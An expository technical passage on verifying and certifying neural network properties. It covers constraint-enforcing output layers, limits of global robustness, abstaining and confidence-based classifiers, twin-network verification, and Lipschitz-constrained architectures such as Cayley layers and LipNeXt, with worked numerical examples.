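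Enforcing the rule need not reduce accuracy. The allowed pairs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Projecting a prediction onto a convex set never moves it farther from a true answer in that set. If the true temperatures are 4 and 6, the raw output (7, 3) is 4.24 away from the truth, while the projected output is 1.41 away and the corrected output is 3.16 away. The drone controllers, which had to learn their rules from penalties, all fitted the data less well.

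A rule containing "or" often makes the allowed set non-convex. Suppose a single output must be at most 2 or at least 5. Projection moves 3.4 to 2, so if the true answer is 5, the error grows from 1.6 to 3. The layer's output also has to jump, because a continuous function cannot go from 2 to 5 without passing through the forbidden values. A small change in the input can then cause a large change in the output, which can conflict with a limit on how fast the network's output may change.

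For labels, a layer can work with probabilities instead. Flinkow and colleagues trained a classifier in 2026 to recognise the visible faces of a die. They wanted it to predict only combinations that are physically possible, and stated this rule for small balls around the images. Take just the faces 1 and 6, which are on opposite sides and can't both be visible. Suppose the network gives them independent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5:

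| Visible | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.30 | 0 |
| Only 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Only 6 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The layer sets the probability of the impossible case to zero and divides the other probabilities by 0.70 so that they add up to 1 again. The rule then holds for every image, including images of pure noise, though the prediction may still be wrong.

Researchers have built several general versions of such layers, which Flinkow and colleagues list in their 2025 paper:

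- CCN+, from 2024, builds logical requirements on the labels into the output layer.
- The Semantic Probabilistic Layer, from 2022, also handles logical rules about labels. It removes impossible combinations as in the die example, and uses *probabilistic circuits* to calculate the sums exactly without listing every combination.
- The Disjunctive Refinement Layer, from 2024, handles numerical outputs and rules made of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The allowed set can be non-convex or in separate pieces. Its purpose is to generate realistic tables of data.
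- The Probabilistic Algebraic Layer, from 2025, extends the probabilistic approach to numerical outputs and non-convex algebraic constraints.

The layer can also enforce a rule of the form "if P(x), then Q(f(x))", because it can check whether the input satisfies P. For property 2, it could check the distance and the two speeds. If they lie in the region and "clear of conflict" has the highest score, the layer could lower that score to just below the next highest.

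This would satisfy property 2 at every input but would almost never change the aircraft's behaviour. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score, and slightly lowering the highest of five scores doesn't change which one is lowest unless the other four are tied. Training with a penalty might change the network's behaviour more, because it also adjusts the weights that produce the other scores. But if the aim is to prevent unnecessary turns, it is better to enforce the stronger rule that "clear of conflict" must have the lowest score, which a layer can do just as easily.

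### Why can't such a layer enforce monotonicity?

An output layer receives one input at a time. It can restrict f(x) to an allowed set S(x), but it can't compare f(x) with the network's output for another input, which checking monotonicity requires.

Suppose the allowed prices for a house of 100 square metres and a house of 120 square metres both include 300,000 and 350,000. The network could then return 350,000 for the smaller house and 300,000 for the larger one, which breaks the rule even though each price is allowed. To prevent this, every price in S(100) would have to be no higher than every price in S(120), and likewise for every other pair of sizes, so the allowed ranges could not overlap. There are uncountably many sizes between 100 and 120, but only countably many non-overlapping ranges of positive width fit on a line. S(x) could therefore contain only a single price at nearly every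 size, and the designer would have fixed the function before training began.

The restriction is even tighter for a Lipschitz bound. If S(x) contains two values, a nearby input x′ must have an output within L‖x − x′‖ of both, so the two values can differ by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. Since x′ can be arbitrarily close to x, the two values must be equal. To guarantee either rule by construction and still leave the network something to learn, the design must constrain the function as a whole.

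Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, put rules about arbitrary pairs of inputs in a separate class, *hyper-properties*, and note that the standard query language for neural network verifiers can't express them without special tools. One solution is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat the pair (x, x′) as a single input. A rule about pairs then becomes a region rule for the double network, so splitting works again. But this doubles the number of inputs, which for ACAS Xu would mean ten instead of five. The verifier already had to examine 2.7 billion boxes for Shi and colleagues' system, which has eight inputs.

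## Can a classifier be robust at every input?

For classifiers, the obvious global property is local robustness at every input at once:

> for every pair x, x′ in the domain with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: arg max f(x) = arg max f(x′)

But on a domain such as the pixel cube, the only classifiers that satisfy this rule give every input the same label.

### Why the label must change somewhere

Suppose a network labels one image a 3 and another a 7, and ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so fading the first image into the second in ten equal steps changes no pixel by more than 0.1 per step. Somewhere in the resulting row of eleven images, the label must change between two neighbours. These are at most ε apart, so the network is not robust at either of them. A smaller ε requires more steps. The argument works on any domain where steps of at most ε can link any two inputs, which includes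 every connected domain.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves slightly more for real-valued inputs. The line between the two images contains a point where the label changes, and every ball around that point, however small, contains inputs with different labels. In the paper's example, inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have label 0, and inputs 0.7 and 1 have label 1. A standard linear classifier labeled all five points correctly and switched labels at about 0.6946. The training point 0.7 is therefore robust only for ε below about 0.0054, and the input where the label switches is not robust at any radius. A threshold of 0.55 would be much better for the training points, but then the input 0.55 would not be robust at any radius.

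Rounding doesn't remove the obstacle, because ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, and the same chain of images exists for any ε of at least that size. A classifier can be robust at every input and still use more than one label only if the domain consists of pieces more than ε apart, in which case each piece can have its own label.

The proof does not determine where the decision boundary lies. If realistic images with different labels were always more than 2ε apart, a classifier could be robust around every one of them, with its boundary passing through meaningless images in between. But a handwritten 4 can change gradually into a 9 as its top closes, through a series of realistic digits. A classifier that recognises both must switch labels somewhere in that series, so it cannot be robust around every digit in it.

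### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino and colleagues fix the definition by letting the classifier abstain. The classifier must not give different labels to two inputs within ε of each other, but it may decline to label either one.

To build such a classifier, start with an ordinary classifier F. The new classifier returns F(x) if a proof shows that F gives the same label everywhere within ε/2 of x, and abstains otherwise. Their second theorem shows that this satisfies the new rule at distance ε:

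1. Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ at most ε apart, and suppose the new classifier answers c₁ and c₂.
2. Their midpoint is at most ε/2 from each of them.
3. F is constant within ε/2 of x₁, so it labels the midpoint c₁. It is also constant within ε/2 of x₂, so it labels the midpoint c₂.
4. F gives the midpoint only one label, so c₁ = c₂.

The midpoint must lie in the domain, as it always does in a box. Any sound method can supply the proofs. Leino and colleagues calculate an abstention score from a bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the rule then holds for any weights that training produces.

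If F switches labels at 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the new classifier abstains between 0.45 and 0.55. An attacker can still turn an answer into an abstention by moving the input from 0.56 to 0.5, but cannot reach the other label with a change of 0.1. The definition also permits a classifier that always abstains, so it is useful only with a measure of how often the classifier answers correctly.

### Requiring robustness only when the network is confident

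Another way to exempt the boundary is to use the network's own confidence. The *softmax* function turns scores z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ), and the largest of these is the confidence. The definition of Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, is

> for every pair x, x′ within ε: if the confidence at x exceeds κ, then x and x′ get the same label

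In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues report that the 2024 rule can be too strict even for networks that seem secure, so they add a version that applies only if the confidence exceeds κ at *both* inputs. Suppose κ = 0.9 and a network labels an image a 3 with 95% confidence and a neighbouring image an 8 with 55% confidence. This pair violates the 2024 rule but not the 2026 one. The weaker rule makes sense if a person reviews all low-confidence cases.

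For such a system, the 2026 rule is the same as the abstention rule, with low confidence in place of abstention. Leino and colleagues' classifier satisfies the rule by design, because it abstains wherever the proof fails. But softmax confidence comes from the network itself, and in a steep network it can rise from 50% to 99% within a tiny distance of the boundary, so someone has to verify the rule after training.

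Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence as the lead of the highest score over the next highest. They look for the smallest lead that guarantees robustness for a given class, rather than choosing a threshold. Their definition also covers changes such as brightening an image or blacking out part of it. Because it applies to all possible images, a single noise image with a large lead can raise the threshold for every photograph. They note that excluding such images would require a formal description of the meaningful ones, which generally doesn't exist.

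### Limiting the change in the scores

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, use the output-change definition that Fukuda and colleagues later adopted, under which a given output may change by at most δ between any two inputs within ε of each other. A network that distinguishes 3s from 7s can satisfy this definition because its scores can change gradually between an image of a 3 and an image of a 7.

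Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that this rule does not capture what people want from a classifier, which is a stable label. But if no score can change by more than δ, a class that leads every other by more than 2δ will keep its lead, so the label will not change. A smaller lead may also be enough.

### Robustness with high probability

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the rule hold at every input. It considers instead how likely the rule is to fail around a random *meaningful* input, where a probabilistic program defines "meaningful". Such a program generates an example of a given class by drawing random values in stages, with later draws depending on earlier ones. Experts can build their knowledge of the subject into the program's structure.

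A sample from the program then gives an estimate of the failure rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent examples are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, if each check is exact. The estimate is valid for inputs that the program generates, so how well it applies to real inputs depends on how closely the program matches reality.

Checking each example exactly is also difficult, so Li and colleagues allow violations in a small share t of the ball around it. This requirement is much weaker than resistance to an attacker. In the earlier 784-pixel example, if the linear score is 0.5 above the point where the label changes, a random point in the ball changes the label with probability below 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker can still change it easily. Li and colleagues argue that existing defences, such as adding noise to the input, can handle violations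 this rare.

### Searching for the worst pair

The standard way to verify an output-change or confidence rule after training is to use two copies of the network. One copy receives x and the other x̂, and every coordinate of x̂ − x must lie between −ε and ε. A solver searches for the pair that maximises |f(x̂) − f(x)|.

For ReLU networks, this is a *mixed-integer programme*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The affine maps are already linear. For a ReLU h = max(0, z) whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

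h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. With 64 hidden neurons in each copy, the two copies need up to 128 such variables, which have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations. A solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

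To find the smallest safe lead, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead maximise the lead over inputs x whose changed version gets a different label. Each such input found gives a lower limit on the safe lead, and the solver's bounds give an upper limit, so the search can stop at any time and still return a valid range.

Wang, Huang and Zhu save time by linking the copies inside the network as well. Their example has inputs between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1, and

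h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂), h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + x₂), f = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

The exact answer is 0.2. For example, f rises from 0.45 at (0.5, 0.6) to 0.65 at (0.6, 0.5). If we bound each copy separately, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.5, so f does too, and all we learn is that the two outputs differ by at most 1.5. But the inputs to h₁ in the two copies differ by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and so do the inputs to h₂. A ReLU never increases a difference, so f can change by at most 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. Tracking the differences makes the bound five times tighter. (A local check around (0, 0) would find a change of at most 0.125, which is less than the true global figure.)

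### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Wang, Huang and Zhu compared their method with two exact ones on networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, with ε = 0.001:

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex verifier | Exact mixed-integer programme | Linked copies with approximation | True δ | Proved δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
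| 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 hours | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |

(The paper's caption swaps the names of the two exact methods, so the headings here follow its text.)

For an MNIST network with 5,824 hidden neurons and ε = 2/255, the approximate method took 3.5 hours. It proved that two of the outputs can change by at most 1.521 and 1.175. PGD found changes of 0.519 and 0.407, so the true maximums lie in between. If one of these outputs exceeds the other by more than 2.7, no input change of at most ε can reverse their order.

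Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) present GROCET in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*. It replaces the solver with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor, and they applied it to networks with over 10,000 hidden neurons. The bounds can also serve as a training penalty, which gradient descent reduces and which does not depend on any training example. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, this penalty improved the bound on output change more than tenfold compared with ordinary regularisation, but lowered test accuracy.

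Progress has been slower for confidence rules. Athavale and colleagues' 2024 method had to approximate softmax with linear pieces, because verifiers did not support it then, and it scaled to about 15 ReLU neurons. Their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with 500 ReLUs, networks with six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 dimensions. It uses *zonotopes*, which describe a set as a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Because the coordinates share these numbers, a zonotope can represent how they vary together, unlike intervals. TwoSafe computes one zonotope for each copy and a third for the difference between them.

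Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, ran for up to three hours per problem on small classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average gap between its lower and upper limits on the safe lead was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. In one case, VHAGaR found the exact lead at which blacking out nine pixels in the centre of an image can no longer turn a 2 into a 3.

These sizes aren't directly comparable because the questions differ. A method that bounds output change always returns a bound, even if it is loose, whereas verifying a fixed confidence threshold requires bounds tight enough to give a yes or no answer. Fukuda and colleagues add branch and bound to an approximate method for output change, splitting the problem into cases to tighten inconclusive bounds.

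### Do checks at sampled points tell us anything?

Most robustness results still come from checking balls around test points. Izza and Marques-Silva criticise this practice, including its use in VNN-COMP, a regular competition for verification tools. Since every classifier with two labels has inputs where it is not robust, they argue that any claim of robustness based on a sample of inputs must be wrong.

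If "robust" means robust at every input, Izza and Marques-Silva are right. But a proof for 200 balls still holds for those balls, and if the inputs at their centers were sampled at random, it also limits the failure rate on new inputs from the same source, as calculated earlier. Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and answer that people infer the input distribution from a negligible fraction of possible inputs, and that an unlikely input can still occur. This is a serious problem when the source changes or an attacker chooses the starting image, but it does not make the sampled result meaningless.

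On average, VHAGaR's lower limit on the safe lead was 9.2 times as high as the one from checking images in the dataset, and 25.6 times as high as the one from random images. Sampling therefore missed inputs that break the rule despite a much larger lead than any violation it found. These inputs may be meaningless images, though, since VHAGaR searches the whole domain.

### Certifying each input when it arrives

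A better answer to the objection is to check each input when it arrives, rather than predict the inputs in advance. The system can try to prove robustness around the input and abstain if the proof fails. Leino and colleagues' classifier works this way, and its guarantee does not depend on the test set resembling the inputs the classifier receives in use.

Suppose a classifier receives an input x′ that may be an altered version of an original x that nobody has seen. If the predicted label is constant within ε of x′, and the alteration was no larger than ε, then x would have received the same label. That label may still be wrong, because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, as *Lipschitz Thinking* notes.

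The test set is still needed to estimate how often the system will answer and how often it will be right. If the inputs change, the guarantee remains valid but the system may stop being useful. For example, on MNIST digits with black pixels raised to 0.3, an attack with radius 0.21 succeeded on 99.95% of images. A sound check for the same network and radius would have to abstain on all of those images.

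The cost depends on the method of proof. For ordinary deep networks, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* explains, exact verifiers can take exponential time, while faster approximate ones often fail to prove robustness that is really there. Leino and colleagues measured how long four methods took to certify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using the same type of network:

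| Method | Whole test set | Average per image |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz bound (Leino and colleagues) | 0.4 s | 0.04 ms |
| Local Lipschitz bounds | 5.8 s | 0.58 ms |
| Wong and Kolter's bounds | 2,515.6 s | 0.25 s |
| Randomised smoothing | 36,845.5 s | 3.7 s |

Randomised smoothing classifies up to 100,000 noisy copies of each input and takes a vote, so its certificate holds only with high probability. The first method is fast because it uses one global bound for every input. The system computes this bound once, after training, and certifying an input then takes little more computation than running the network.

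A camera that produces 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each. On these averages, either Lipschitz method would fit and the other two would not, though a single image may take longer because processing images in batches lowers the average. For a medical scan or a loan application, a wait of seconds or even minutes may be acceptable. The system could then use an exact verifier with a time limit and abstain whenever the verifier times out. For the MNIST networks that Flinkow and colleagues trained with Quantitative Linear Logic, a system with a 30-second limit could have answered in about 46% of cases.

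Abstention also requires an acceptable fallback when the classifier gives no answer. A clinic can refer a difficult scan to a doctor, but a moving car needs a safe action to take instead.

Run-time certificates can't help with decisions that depend on future inputs. Wang, Huang and Zhu give the example of proving that a car will not crash in the next three seconds, before its camera has taken the images. In their simulated cruise control system, a network estimates the distance to the car in front. They proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568, for every image within set limits on each pixel. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error gives 0.1298, less than the 0.14 that the controller can tolerate. But 0.0730 is the largest error on their dataset, not a proved maximum, so the conclusion that the car is safe still depends on sampled images.

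### Does the proof cover the program that runs?

A proof about a network usually assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore distinguishes the theoretical network from the deployed one. Errors in the certifier also matter when certificates are produced at run time, since nobody will review each result.

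*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that earlier certifiers for globally robust networks could wrongly certify inputs, and that an attacker could exploit this. One cause is power iteration, a common way to calculate how much a matrix can stretch a vector. It approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz bound that is too small and makes the network look more robust than it is. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code.

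Their specification did not settle how to account for rounding in the network itself. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) adds a margin for rounding errors, but this requires n·u to be much smaller than 1, where n is the number of inputs to a layer and u is the relative rounding error. For a layer with 784 inputs, n·u is about 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 0.38 in 16-bit. In the paper's experiments, the method certified inputs at 32 bits but none at 16 bits.

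## How are networks built with a global Lipschitz bound?

The fast run-time certificates of Leino and colleagues rely on an upper bound on the network's global Lipschitz constant. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) point out in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, so the worst-case computing time probably grows exponentially with network size. Designers therefore use an upper bound that is easy to compute, and choose layers that keep it close to the true value.

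### Multiplying the layers' bounds

Suppose one layer never stretches a distance by more than a factor L₁, and the next never by more than L₂. Two inputs at distance d are at most L₁d apart after the first layer and at most L₂L₁d apart after both. For K layers,

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(f₁) · Lip(f₂) · … · Lip(f_K)

The Lipschitz constant of an affine map Wx + b depends only on W, because b cancels when we subtract one output from another. In the Euclidean norm, this constant is the *spectral norm* ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases a difference, so its constant is 1. The bound for a plain ReLU network is therefore the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices, and we can compute it without data.

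The product can be far too large. Take a first layer that doubles x₁ and halves x₂, then a ReLU, then a layer that halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The result is

f(x₁, x₂) = (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂))

which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. The product assumes that both layers stretch the same direction most, and here they stretch different ones. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is 4¹⁰, or about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

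Analysing the layers together gives tighter bounds. LipSDP does this by optimising over matrices, but in the version that Abdeen and colleagues use for training, the computation grows with the cube of the number of activation functions. To handle larger networks, they split the condition into one for each layer. The best value for each layer is then the square of its spectral norm, so the bound is again the product of the layers' spectral norms.

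The alternative is to choose layers for which the product of their spectral norms isn't a loose bound. A square matrix is *orthogonal* if WᵀW = I, which means that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. A chain of orthogonal matrices therefore has a spectral norm of exactly 1, the same as the product. Most designs use layers that are orthogonal, or that at least have a Lipschitz constant no greater than 1, which makes the network *1-Lipschitz*. Choosing 1 rather than 5 makes no difference to robustness, because multiplying all the scores by 5 also multiplies the gaps between them by 5.

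*Lipschitz Thinking* groups the methods by where they impose the constraint: in the loss, in the network or in the optimiser.

### A penalty that pulls weights towards orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, leave W free and add a penalty to the loss:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here the norm squared is the sum of the squared entries, so the penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. Its effect is easiest to see on the *singular values* of W, the factors by which W stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and an orthogonal matrix has only singular values of 1. With β and the step size both ½, one gradient step on the penalty changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Starting from 0.5, this gives

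0.5 → 0.688 → 0.869 → 0.975 → 0.999

The correction alone would soon make the weights orthogonal to within rounding error, but the prediction loss moves them away from orthogonality at every training step, and repeating the correction many times after each step takes too long. The final weights are therefore only close to orthogonal, and the small errors multiply across layers. If 32 layers each have a spectral norm of 1.02, the product is 1.88, so a certificate that assumed L = 1 could claim a radius 88% too large. A valid certificate has to use the product of upper bounds on the final weights' spectral norms.

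### Weights that are orthogonal for every parameter value

A *parameterisation* removes this problem. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where the formula Φ produces an admissible matrix whatever θ is. The Cayley map, for example, is

A = θ − θᵀ, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Let θ have the rows (0.7, 0.9) and (0.4, −1.2). Subtracting the transpose removes the diagonal and leaves A with the rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), where a = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. For any a, the formula gives W the rows

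(1 − a², −2a) / (1 + a²) and (2a, 1 − a²) / (1 + a²)

With a = 0.5, the rows of W are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). They are perpendicular and each has length 1, so W is a rotation. It sends (1, 2) to (−1, 2), which has the same length. A training step that changes θ changes the angle, but W remains a rotation.

The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, works too. In the 2 × 2 case A² = −a²I, so the series adds up to the matrix with rows (cos a, sin a) and (−sin a, cos a), again a rotation. Neither map can produce a reflection, such as the matrix that swaps two coordinates. A newer map called BRO builds its matrices from reflections.

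A simpler parameterisation divides a matrix by its spectral norm. This also gives a 1-Lipschitz layer, but it can shrink some directions much more than the bound requires. For example, a matrix that doubles x₁ and halves x₂ becomes one that preserves x₁ and divides x₂ by four. After ten such layers, differences in x₂ have shrunk by a factor of about a million and hardly affect the network's output.

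A parameterisation adds computation mainly during training, because every pass has to compute Φ(θ) and backpropagate through it. After training, the system can compute W once and store it.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because the matrix of a convolution covers the whole image. For an image of 32 × 32 positions with 64 numbers at each, the matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. If the convolution wraps round at the edges, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, one for each frequency. The Fourier transform preserves lengths up to a fixed factor, so applying the Cayley map to each small matrix makes the whole convolution orthogonal. But each layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

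### Steps that never leave the orthogonal matrices

Instead of a formula inside the network, one can change the way the optimiser updates the weights. Suppose W is orthogonal and G is the gradient of the loss. An ordinary step, W − ηG, almost always produces a matrix that isn't orthogonal. The alternative is

W ← W · exp(−ηS), where S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW)

S is skew-symmetric (Sᵀ = −S), so the exponential is orthogonal. The new W is a product of two orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. In two dimensions, the update rotates W by a small angle. Adding the same small change instead would move W along a straight line and lengthen it. If the change has size 0.1, each step makes every vector longer by a factor of √1.01, and 1,000 steps make it longer by a factor of about 145.

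*LipNeXt* uses this method to train networks with one to two billion parameters. Computing the exponential of a large matrix exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, so the exponent is close to zero. *LipNeXt* therefore stops the series after two to four powers of the exponent, depending on its size, and computes the full exponential only for large steps. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out the calculation that makes the exponent skew-symmetric, but the method needs it.)

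The shortened series does not produce an exactly orthogonal matrix. If the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, the method keeps only the first two powers, and a single step can stretch a vector by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of its length. Over a thousand steps, this could add up to 0.02%. To stop these errors from accumulating, *LipNeXt* replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data.

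*LipNeXt* also adapts a common trick in which the optimiser periodically resets the weights to the average of their current and earlier values. The average of two rotations usually isn't a rotation. For example, averaging rotations by 0° and 90° gives a matrix that shrinks every vector by 29%. *LipNeXt* instead starts from the earlier matrix and applies half of the rotation accumulated since then, which in this example gives a rotation by 45°.

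### How LipNeXt does without convolutions

The optimiser works on matrices, and *Lipschitz Thinking* knows of no equivalent that acts directly on convolution kernels. *LipNeXt* avoids them. Inside the network, an image is a grid of positions with a list of numbers, called channels, at each one. Each block of the network does the following:

1. It adds a learned number to all the channels at each position, which lets later steps tell positions apart.
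2. It multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. It moves a sixteenth of the channels one position up, and equal shares down, left and right. The other three quarters stay in place.
4. It multiplies the channels by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix M, and adds a constant.
5. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Adding constants, multiplying by orthogonal matrices and shifting all preserve distances between inputs. Shifting does so because values that leave the image on one side come back on the opposite side. Taking an absolute value never increases a distance. Each block is therefore 1-Lipschitz as long as R and M stay orthogonal during training.

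Only the shift moves information between positions. Without it, R and Rᵀ cancel, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Each block moves information by one position, so a deep stack can combine distant parts of the image. After the last block, the network takes each channel's Euclidean norm over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

*LipNeXt* shifts pixels instead of applying a learned filter, and gives a theorem to support this choice. If a convolution acts on a single channel, wraps round at the edges and preserves all distances, its kernel must have exactly one non-zero entry, which is 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

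In one dimension, this is because a kernel that preserves all lengths must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel has at least two non-zero entries, a copy can be shifted so that its first non-zero entry lines up with the original's last one. Only these two non-zero entries overlap, and their product isn't zero, so the kernel and this copy aren't perpendicular.

This argument requires an image wide enough that the copies don't also overlap by wrapping around it. The theorem as printed omits this condition and fails on very small images. On a circle of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves every distance. For a k × k kernel, an image of at least 2k − 1 pixels in each direction is enough, so the theorem holds for 3 × 3 kernels on images of at least 5 × 5 pixels. The theorem also doesn't cover convolutions that mix channels, which can be orthogonal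 without being shifts, as the Cayley construction shows.

### From the margin to a certified radius

Suppose the network gives its top class the score F_y and a rival the score F_j. If the input moves by a distance r, the whole vector of scores moves by at most Lr. The lead F_y − F_j is the product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most √2 · Lr. The label therefore can't change within a radius of

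r = (F_y − F_j) / (√2 · L)

where j is the class with the second-highest score. With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the lead is 1.4 and the certified radius is 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99.

If the score vector moves by a total distance r, the top score and its rival can't both change by r. In the worst case, the top score falls by r/√2 and the rival's rises by r/√2, so the lead falls by √2r. Bounding each score separately is simpler, but it allows the lead to fall by 2r and gives a radius of only 0.70. This gain is specific to the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, both scores can change by the full amount, so the divisor is 2L.

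Leino and colleagues use an even better bound, with a separate constant for each pair of classes. This constant is the product of the norms of all layers except the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last layer. If the earlier layers are 1-Lipschitz and the rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the difference is (0.2, −0.6) and the constant is its length, 0.63. The same lead of 1.4 now certifies a radius of 2.2. The constant is small because the two classes rely on similar features, so a change in the input that lowers one score tends to lower the other.

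The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and it can be much smaller than that distance. The two are equal if the top class's lead over the runner-up falls at the maximum rate the Lipschitz bound allows, all the way to the boundary. If the lead falls more slowly, the boundary is farther away than the certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes *signed distance classifiers*, which are designed to change at the maximum rate everywhere so that their output measures the distance to the boundary.

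The same calculation works for networks with many outputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Suppose three pixels have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25, all the others have radii above 0.3, and an attacker can move the image by up to 0.3. Any one of the three could change on its own, but several can change together only if their squared radii add up to at most 0.3² = 0.09. The first two add up to 0.05 and all three to 0.1125, so at most two pixels can change. Sorting the pixels by radius gives this limit for a whole image, and Massena and colleagues report certifying a 1024 × 1024 image in under 0.1 seconds.

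### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network's certified radii can be valid but all close to zero. An unconstrained network can widen the gap between its top two class scores by scaling up its weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network has to use directions in which the classes differ. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, their certified balls can't overlap, so their radii add up to at most D. The training loss determines how the network divides that distance between the two images.

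Let M be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so M is negative if the answer is wrong. The most direct loss is

max(0, √2 · Lε − M)

which is zero exactly when the network is right and its certificate reaches ε. For the usual CIFAR-10 radius, ε = 36/255, the required lead is 0.20 when L = 1. An image with M = 0.15 adds 0.05 to the loss, and an image with M = 0.30 adds nothing.

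A smoother version subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a *temperature* t, and applies the usual classification loss. With two classes it is

t · log(1 + e^(−(M − m)/t))

The temperature t controls how large the loss gradient remains after an image has reached its target. When M exceeds m by 0.1, the gradient is still 48% of its maximum if t = 1, but only 12% if t = 0.05. A high temperature therefore favours large certified radii, but it lowers ordinary accuracy because more of the variation allowed by the Lipschitz bound is used on easy images.

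Leino and colleagues instead train with the score of their "abstain" class. In the version with a single constant L, this score is

F_abstain = (second-highest score) + √2 · Lε

With scores of 3.0 and 1.6, L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the abstain score is 2.31, which is below 3.0, so the network answers. With ε = 1.2, the abstain score is 3.30, so the network abstains. It switches at ε = 0.99, the certified radius. Training uses an ordinary classification loss in which "abstain" is never the right answer, so the network can lower its loss either by increasing the top score's lead over the others or by reducing L.

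Because of the second option, this method does not need orthogonal layers. L is the product of the layers' norms, and gradient descent reduces it along with the rest of the loss. Training also brings this product closer to the true Lipschitz constant. The product was about 10⁷ for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 15.8 for one trained with the abstain class. A search found inputs where the second network stretches distances by a factor of 11.0, so its true constant is at least about 70% of the bound. The figure is 83% on MNIST and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

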